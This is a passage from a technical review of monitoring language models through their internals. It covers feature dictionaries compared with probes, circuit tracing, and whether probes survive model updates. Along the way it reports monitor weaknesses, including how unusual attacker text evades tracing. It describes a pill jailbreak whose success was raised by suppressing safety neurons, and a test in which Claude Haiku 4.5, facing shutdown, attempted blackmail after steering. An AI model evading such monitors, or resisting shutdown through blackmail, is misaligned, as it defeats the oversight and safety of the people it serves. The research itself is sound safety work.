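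The researchers had expected features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few clear concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. But the plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on those prompts. The best single feature did not fit even the training data well. A classifier using about 20 features did, but it transferred worse than the linear probe. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

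To test whether the dictionary was losing information, the DeepMind researchers trained plain probes on the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on prompts similar to the training data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The lost information therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar inputs, which is a serious drawback for monitoring a public system. However, the test was poorly suited to showing any advantage of features, because a plain probe already scored 0.999, leaving almost no room for improvement.

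*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested features on 113 classification tasks. It included conditions in which the researchers thought features might help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Features occasionally outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods produced no consistent gain. Features also had no lasting advantage on tasks that involved reading many tokens, because simple alternatives achieved similar results.

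### Results since then

One commercial project in October 2025 found the opposite. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes detectors for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire could not train on customers' private messages, so it trained on synthetic ones. A classifier using features from Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal data in real messages than plain probes or attention probes did.

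The result shows that features can improve transfer, but perhaps only for certain tasks. The detector classified individual tokens, often in Japanese, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts, mostly in English. In a separate comparison on English-only text, features had no advantage. Goodfire also used a fairly small dictionary of 32,768 features and suspects that larger ones generalise worse. A small text classifier that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task did as well as the feature classifier on one measure and better on another.

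The 2026 evidence on deception mostly confirms earlier findings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either activations from a layer of Gemma 2 27B or 131,072 features from the same layer. They then tested the probes on four different kinds of lie. The last two columns below show how well a probe could detect a kind of lie it was trained on, with the help of a follow-up question.

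| What the model lied about | Activations, AUROC | Features, AUROC | Activations, same kind of lie | Features, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

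The features kept nearly all the information a probe needed, but they did not help it transfer to other lies. Neither version would be usable as a monitor, because most scores in the first two columns are at or below chance. Moustafa and colleagues see some benefit from features in the two hazardous settings, but the largest AUROC gain there for any of their seven probes is 0.01.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, changed what the dictionary learns from. They averaged the activations of all n tokens in one turn of a conversation,

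x̄ = (1/n) Σ_t x_t

and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Their dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B has 32,768 features, with about 128 active at a time. An ordinary dictionary of this kind would give about 64,000 feature values for a 500-token reply, while the turn-averaged one gives about 128.

In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, but a turn-averaged feature was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". That feature would be very useful to a monitor if it stayed inactive on correct answers, but a single wrong answer is not enough to establish that.

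In 79.7% of comparisons, a language-model judge found that the turn-averaged features described a turn more fully than the highest-scoring ordinary features did. The turn-averaged features were worse at capturing details. When the judge had to identify which of ten texts a list of features came from, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with ordinary ones.

These tests compare dictionaries with each other, not with probes, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2025 findings. A short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a long turn, so averaging features over a turn also has the same weakness as DeepMind's mean linear probe. Turn-averaged features are better suited to traits that run through a whole reply, such as a persona.

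Most of the comparisons between features and probes also rely on AUROC, which doesn't show how well either performs at strict thresholds. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test was too small to measure this reliably, because it contained only 373 harmless passages, and a 1% false positive rate would mean fewer than four false alarms.

### What features offer without labelled data

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that the tests used dictionaries for the wrong purpose. When an operator already knows what to look for and has examples, a probe should outperform a dictionary, because the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation contains less information than the original. They see a dictionary's strength as suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

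According to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, its researchers usually start from transcripts of worrying behaviour, identify important features active in them, and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The work is slow because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature values or more, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

In DeepMind's negative study, learned features exposed a shortcut in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, so the features contributed to the plain probe's excellent result.

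Features are convenient for finding faults in datasets but not necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the texts that a plain probe scored highest. Still, a developer can inspect training data with an existing feature dictionary for a small open model, even when the finished probe will run on a different model. This requires far fewer resources than most uses of features and is probably the easiest to justify.

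Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to DeepMind's post, thinks the tests missed a more valuable use of features, which is letting people choose or exclude them by their meaning. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. No probe can learn from these labels alone whether it should detect profession or gender, but a person could remove the features about gender and keep the rest. Marks thinks a fair test would allow this kind of selection, instead of only limiting how many features a classifier may use.

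This argument is sound in principle but has little evidence behind it. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well on the task meant to demonstrate the method. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

The standard benchmark for removing such shortcuts is also unreliable. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) found that, at the usual setting, the benchmark's scores for two of four dictionaries fell during training, as if training had made the dictionaries worse.

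Discovering unknown dangers also requires a dictionary that contains features for them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. Real activations may behave differently, but a new kind of misuse would be rare in training text, so its features are among those a dictionary is most likely to lack.

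For known harms, a shortage of labels is rarely a strong reason to choose features. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. An operator with no examples can ask a language model directly. Features make more sense for finding problems offline, after which the operator can collect examples and train a probe to detect them.

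### The cost and faults of a dictionary

A dictionary normally covers one layer of one model, and a large one takes a lot of training. Tillman and Mossing's had 512,000 features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversation. Small research dictionaries need much less training. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single A100. DeepMind found that fine-tuning an existing dictionary on chat data worked about as well as training a new one, which helps operators who start from a published dictionary.

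Running the encoder can also take a lot of compute. Qwen2.5-7B's activations are 3,584 numbers wide, so an encoder with 32,768 features has 3,584 × 32,768 ≈ 117 million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the encoder performs about 235 million operations per token, compared with about 14 billion for the model itself.

| Monitor on one layer | Operations per token | Share of the model's own computation |
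|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 7,168 | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 selected features | 7.2 million | 0.05% |
| Dictionary of 32,768 features | 235 million | 1.7% |
| Dictionary of 512,000 features | 3.7 billion | 26% |

Running the smaller dictionary on all 28 layers would add 47%. The delay to users can be longer than expected from the arithmetic alone, because the encoder's weights also occupy GPU memory and take time to read. Blum and colleagues' timings include these effects, so they are a better guide.

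Most of this computation can be avoided by computing only selected features, but a TopK encoder cannot do this directly because it has to compare all the values to find the largest. Tillman and Mossing therefore replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training, so that each feature can be computed separately. Turn averaging also saves computation by running the encoder once per turn. A 200-token reply then takes one encoder run instead of 200, but the operator has to wait until the turn ends to get the final features.

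Even a wide dictionary leaves out part of the activation. The ordinary dictionary that Der and colleagues trained for comparison had a reconstruction error equal to 16% of the activations' average squared length. A monitor that uses only the features has no access to that remainder.

Learned features may not match the concepts an operator wants to detect. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower features, so a threshold on any one of them misses the cases the others cover. A general feature can also miss cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a concealment feature may stay at zero on text about rootkits, a type of hidden malware, because a separate rootkit feature represents them. An operator would have to find and combine all the relevant features, which is much of what a classifier learns to do from examples.

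Retraining can also change the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can behave alike even when their features are not reproducible. An operator who replaces one dictionary with another of similar quality may therefore have to choose features, check labels and set thresholds again.

The usual quality scores give little protection against these faults. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose directions or activation patterns they had partly or wholly fixed at random. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for classification with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One of the restrictions left considerable room for learning, since it only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A high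 score therefore does not guarantee that trained features are the right ones, though the results do not show that they are meaningless.

Chanin's audit found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished four versions of one dictionary design, and four of those seven assessed reconstruction. The most dependable test of usefulness was classification on the 113 datasets from the Kantamneni study. An operator choosing a dictionary would do best to test it the same way on their own labelled cases.

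Feature labels are another source of error. The DeepMind researchers point out that average label scores can be misleading, because a few features with no clear meaning may be active on a large share of all tokens. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

A feature's label can be plausible but wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that both seemed to represent the colour green, taken from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass and suppressed one feature, the answer changed to red. Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature concerned the numerical codes for green in web design.

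Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. It scored 0.457 when shown the texts that most activated the features, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. Information about the later features each one influenced and the output words it promoted improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

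Several features related to desperation presented the same difficulty. In a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 was about to be shut down, strengthening one of them led the model to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. Most of the others appeared to concern talking about desperation. A monitor that tracked one of these could raise an alarm whenever a user described a desperate situation, yet miss cases where the model was about to act on its own.

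## Circuit tracing and the tests of its accuracy

Two features can look alike even though only one affects what the model says, as Anthropic found with its two "green" features. Circuit tracing is meant to tell such features apart. Anthropic published the current form of the method in March 2025. The method has explained some individual answers convincingly, but its explanations often have large gaps, and producing one for every request would take too much computation and interpretation.

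### From a model to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one layer but not the computation that produced it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to imitate the MLP parts of the model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature values at that layer are

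a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the imitation of the layer's MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ^ℓ close to the real MLP output and penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take 210 hours on an H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

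Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but makes mistakes. To correct these mistakes for a single prompt, the researchers run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which control how much information each token receives from each earlier one, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise activations. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because the error terms would make the outputs match even if the features were meaningless.

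With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is the weight of the edge between them:

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the value of s, d_s^ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. J^ℓ describes how the frozen attention and the residual stream carry a change from s's token at layer ℓ to t's token and layer. The sum runs from s's layer to the one before t's. Suppose a_s is 4 and s writes at two layers. If the two directions it writes, once carried forward, have dot products of 0.3 and 0.2 with e_t, the edge weight is 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. One backward pass through the model, similar to those used in training, gives the weights of all the edges into t.

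The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the software prunes it. It ignores the signs of the edges and converts the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1. If A is now the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct edges, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. By default the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still be left, so a researcher reads the texts that activate each feature, labels it, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes".

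### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

A simplified graph with invented numbers shows how such a question can be settled:

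| Node | Inputs, as shares |
|---|---|
| "Austin" (the output) | "Texas" 0.5, "say a capital" 0.3, error 0.2 |
| "Texas" | the word "Dallas" 0.8, error 0.2 |
| "say a capital" | the word "capital" 1.0 |

The word "Dallas" affects the output only through "Texas", so its influence is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The influence of "capital" is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. The error terms, which nobody can interpret, account for the remaining 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

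The real graph contained the same two-step route and a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most persuasive test, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

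These interventions are good evidence that the intermediate step is real, especially because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before running them. They are weaker evidence about the details of the graph, because the researchers usually had to push features to negative values (setting them to zero often changed too little) and tried several ranges of layers before using the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues add that the procedure almost guarantees some of the agreement, because a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from the same frozen weights that produced the graph. The informative effects are those further along the chain, especially on the model's answer.

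### How closely the graphs match the model

The two Anthropic papers also report more systematic tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model, without error terms, chose the same next token as the original | 50% |
| Influence on the output that came through features from the prompt's tokens, in one example graph | 61% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
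| Cosine similarity between the effects of the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original, one layer later | about 0.8 |
| Prompts for which the researchers found the graphs satisfying | about a quarter |

The 50% figure comes from an 18-layer research model. It would probably be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easily predicted tokens by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original on half of the non-trivial tokens cannot be used in place of it, so the error terms are necessary.

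The second row shows the effect of those terms. In that graph, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. These have no inputs in the graph, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past them. A more lenient measure, called completeness, gives partial credit based on the share of each important node's inputs that came from something other than an error. The same graph scored 0.80. An ordinary transcoder, whose features write to only one layer, had a similar completeness of 0.78, but only 37% of the influence came through features all the way from the prompt.

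The correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts, is high enough for the graph to help choose which features to test, but too low to predict the size of an effect reliably. Differences between the corrected replacement model and the original also grow over later layers, and the predicted size of an effect can become badly wrong even when its direction is roughly right. These errors matter for explanations of complex behaviour, where the chain from the prompt to the output may be long.

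The last row is the researchers' own rough estimate, for prompts they had chosen to try. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in successful cases they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. An investigator can accept a success rate of one in four because they can try several related prompts, but that rate would be far too low for a monitor, which has to judge the request it is given.

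In one example, a user asked Haiku to write an office macro that would find passwords and send them out, disguising the request with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes in the graph for the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had set off the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Attackers often write unusual text deliberately, so a monitor based on such graphs could fail when people are trying to evade it.

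Circuit tracing also fails to explain why a model attends to particular parts of the text, because the method treats attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following the letter B. It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that information affected where the model directed its attention. The researchers found the relevant "correct answer" features only through a separate investigation.

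Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an answer. For example, a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. If the model has learned little else about the person, it may make something up, partly because of features that the graph doesn't show. Researchers can find these features by comparing a familiar name with an unfamiliar one. But they need to suspect the cause first, so a monitor that traced each request on its own would miss it.

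### Replications and public tools

Other groups could soon check the method themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library and a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph for a small open model without setting up a GPU. The library first supported Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit-Tracer*, the paper describing it, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

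In the 2025 review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath joined researchers from five organisations to compare results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had written its own library, Goodfire had built a private version, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, and their graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. They also confirmed that cross-layer transcoders usually capture more of the computation than ordinary ones, though not dramatically more.

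Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 that help it complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. These neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, which predicted tokens with 59% accuracy. It found several features that respond to larger numbers, as expected. But the feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted high years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in '90.

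This could be an effect of examining one feature at a time, as Goodfire suggests, since several features together might still compare the years correctly. Goodfire also chose its features from a graph of a single prompt. The result still shows the risk of inferring a general rule from one graph. The feature would look like a detector of later years in a graph of the 1711 prompt alone, and only the tests with other starting years showed that it was not.

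Some research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. In another part of the 2025 review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into many separate pieces. The graph may then predict the right answer to each sum while misrepresenting how the model calculates it. If an operator bases a fix or an alarm on that graph, it may work on the prompts already studied but fail on new ones.

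*Query Circuits* searches the original model, rather than an imitation built with transcoders, for a small part that is enough to reproduce the model's answer to a single question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, about 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on a question. Using the original model avoids the errors of an imitation, but its connections have no labels, so the result is harder to read.

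### Automating the interpretation

Labelling and grouping the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Several teams have tried to automate this work with language models.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made the simplest attempt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature using five texts that activate it and the output words it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorted the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merged or removed redundant or irrelevant groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

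Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, so the labels referred to something the model used. However, the researchers already knew what the circuit should look like, and capitals are an easy subject to label. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier work had found.

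They also compared the automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model could match individual features to the automatic groups 81% of the time, against 67% for the human-made groups, and did equally well with both at recognising texts that activated them. These scores measure how clear the descriptions are, not whether a group explains the output, and the method ignores the graph's edges when it forms the groups.

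*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by which words of the prompt activate them and which output words they promote. It works directly with the model's neurons, so an operator does not need to train a transcoder. Language models then describe the groups, and other language models score the descriptions by trying to predict the neurons' effects. On one Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as an expert's, averaging 0.77 against 0.78. The automatic descriptions of effects on the output scored higher than the expert's, 0.81 against 0.65, though the system could pick the best of 20 attempts.

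Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak in which an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Suppressing a group of 13 neurons labelled as a safety response to pills raised this to 88%. Doubling the activity of another group of 23 neurons, which responded to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%, and suppressing that group lowered it to 12%. Changing the neurons also made some answers incoherent. The share reached 21% when the safety group was suppressed, compared with 5% normally.

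This result is the most relevant of these to monitoring, because it identifies components that help determine whether a real attack works. The labels still need checking, though. Suppressing a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated the harmful answers completely, but Arora and colleagues concluded that the group seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general. An operator who relied on the label would have misunderstood both what the group does and the side effects of suppressing it.

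Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), try to improve labels by testing features on a set of related prompts. A feature that responds to the same concept in several of these prompts gets a more specific label than it would from only the texts that activate it most. They point out that automatic labels are often not tested by intervention, which makes the intervention tests in both Patel and Arora useful.

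The most ambitious of these systems does more than label the graph. Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Oracle*, built a team of language-model agents that answers questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents follow connections through the graph and can alter features to test an idea. A new task needs only written instructions and suitable tools, with no further training. Tan and colleagues tried three tasks:

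- finding misleading features that affect a probe's verdict;
- discovering what a model is hiding after training to keep a word secret, as in the game Taboo;
- finding changes to features that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

On all three, Circuit Oracle scored about as well as specialised methods or better. These results suggest that agents can take over much of the expert's work. They are weaker evidence that the graphs themselves are useful, because the specialised methods did not use them. Where the scores were comparable, an operator could have done about as well without tracing any circuits.

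The task involving probes may be the most useful for production. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces what contributes to a probe's score instead of to the next word. For a toxicity probe, a small and consistent set of features explained much of the score. For a probe that judged whether film reviews were positive, the features explained only part of the score, perhaps because the meaning of a review depends on whole sentences. In another case, a feature that helped mark prompts as requiring reasoning responded to the two-option form of questions, such as "formal or casual". A developer who found such a shortcut before deployment could add training examples to correct it, and the live monitor would still be an ordinary probe.

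### Obstacles to running it on every request

Automation could remove most of the reading time. Suppose a probe flags 10,000 of a million requests, as in the earlier example of a 1% false positive rate. At one to two hours per graph, people would need 10,000 to 20,000 hours to read a graph for each flag. A language model could label the graphs for $500 to $6,000 at Patel and colleagues' prices. Those prices are for short prompts to a model with 2 billion parameters, so labeling graphs for a large model would cost more, but still far less than paying experts.

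The backward computation is harder to avoid. A graph needs one backward pass for each active feature whose inputs it shows, whereas a probe needs none. At 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt has 235,000 active features. The software can save time by starting from the output and following only the strongest influences, but that may still mean hundreds or thousands of passes. Each graph explains a single token of the answer, so an operator would have to choose which token to trace or repeat the work many times. Using a language model to read the graph does not reduce this computation.

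The computation needed for tracing would matter less if it ran only on flagged requests, after the answer had gone out. Even then, a better reader of the graph could not recover what the graph leaves out. If the crucial step happened in the attention patterns or inside an error node, a language model might write a fluent explanation of the remaining nodes and miss the cause. This could be worse than no explanation, because a reviewer might act on it. Improving the tracing itself could reduce these omissions. Researchers have proposed versions of the method that account for attention, and better transcoders should shrink the error nodes.

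Long agent transcripts make circuit tracing harder because an ordinary graph has separate nodes for every token. Der and colleagues built smaller graphs from their turn-averaged features. With four layers and up to 128 active features per layer, a conversation of 250 tokens in 10 turns has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. By the same formula, an agent transcript of 100,000 tokens in 500 turns would have 256,000 instead of 51 million.

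They demonstrated the method on a 14-turn conversation from a public dataset, in which a chatbot at first refused a user, then complied, and finally repeated itself meaninglessly. Qwen2.5-7B read the transcript but had not written the replies, so the graph shows how Qwen processed the text, not why the original chatbot wrote it. Pruning reduced the graph from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000. A researcher then traced a path by hand from the repetition back to features for jailbreaks, nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which did not explain the repetition. A single conversation chosen by the researchers cannot show how often the method works. Across 300 other conversations, the agreement between edge weights and the effects of interventions fell as the number of turns rose from two to six,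 and was weakest for the turn-averaged features. An agent may take hundreds of turns, so the method's accuracy on long tasks is largely unknown.

A probe's score can be compared with a threshold, but there is no agreed way to decide whether to raise an alarm from the hundreds of labelled nodes in a graph of a long transcript, even if the graph is accurate. An operator could, for example, flag a request when features for concealment supply more than a certain share of the influence on the output. Der and colleagues measured shares of this kind for a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, using questions that each called for one paragraph. The right paragraph's share rose in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, while the paragraphs' normal shares ranged from about 4% to 20%. A threshold on such small changes would probably produce many errors.

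A language model could also read the graph and give a verdict. Patel and colleagues came closest to this. They generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, asked GPT-5.4 to rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top 10, of which they found two worth presenting. In one, the prompt was about a highway that follows "the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This is a sensible way to find research material, but GPT-5.4 was rating interest rather than danger, and nobody counted what it had missed among the other 990 graphs. An operator who wanted to use such a judge as a monitor would need to measure its error rates on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, just as for a probe.

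An operator may not need to trace each request once a circuit is known. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the contributions of the "ridiculous" group and the safety group had correlations of 0.71 and −0.70, respectively, with how often different versions of the jailbreak worked. A monitor could read those 36 neurons as the model runs, using about as much compute as a small probe. It would still have to pass the same tests as any other probe, including tests on patients who are impatient but harmless.

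## Tests of whether monitors survive changes to the model and its serving setup

Researchers ran nearly all the probes described so far on the same model version that supplied their training data. Operators can't count on that for long, because developers fine-tune, compress and replace deployed models, and serving engines change the details of the arithmetic from one moment to the next. In most of the 2026 tests, probes still scored harmful requests above harmless ones after an update, but their thresholds often stopped working.

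### Why a probe belongs to one model

A probe's weights are fixed, so the probe depends on the model continuing to represent a property in the same place, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Harmful requests average (3, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The probe has weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first number, and it flags a request if that number exceeds 2. An update then rotates every activation anticlockwise around the origin by an angle θ, turning (x, y) into

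(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

The probe and its threshold stay as they were.

| Rotation | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30° anticlockwise | 1.60 | −0.13 | 1.73 |
| 30° clockwise | 3.60 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| 90° anticlockwise | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

The two groups are still 2 units apart after every rotation, so a retrained probe would work as well as the old one did before the rotation. Along the old probe's direction, the gap shrinks to 2 cos θ. At 30° that is 87% of the original, enough to rank most requests correctly, but the threshold of 2 no longer separates the groups well. The probe misses most harmful requests after the anticlockwise rotation and flags many harmless ones after the clockwise rotation.

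Real updates rotate activations by about this much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models, which have had no training as assistants, with two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet applying the base models' probes unchanged to the successors changed AUROC by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones containing the same alarming words.

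The angle θ is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, while cos θ predicts 82% to 86%. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so they can move in many directions perpendicular to the probe's weights without changing the probe's score.

A probe's direction may rotate most when a base model is first trained into an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and tracked its direction across the training stages of OLMo, an open model family. The base model's direction was about 44° from those of the later stages in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion one. The later stages were within 4° of one another. This is encouraging for operators, who mostly update models that are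 already assistants, but the result covers only one property in one model family.

### Which updates make probes stale

The broadest test of routine updates is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026). Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the models. The test covered 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training samples per probe. Some compressed versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations, all of which met the minimum accuracy for inclusion.

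Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. An operator can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
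|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and it seems to preserve most of the activations' geometry too. Merging made no difference, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the new weights, not from how the operator served them.

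Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57%. But the refusal probe stayed fairly stable after fine-tuning on safety and refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't always break the probe that monitors it. AUROC also understated some of the damage. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points, the largest such loss among the four types of probe.

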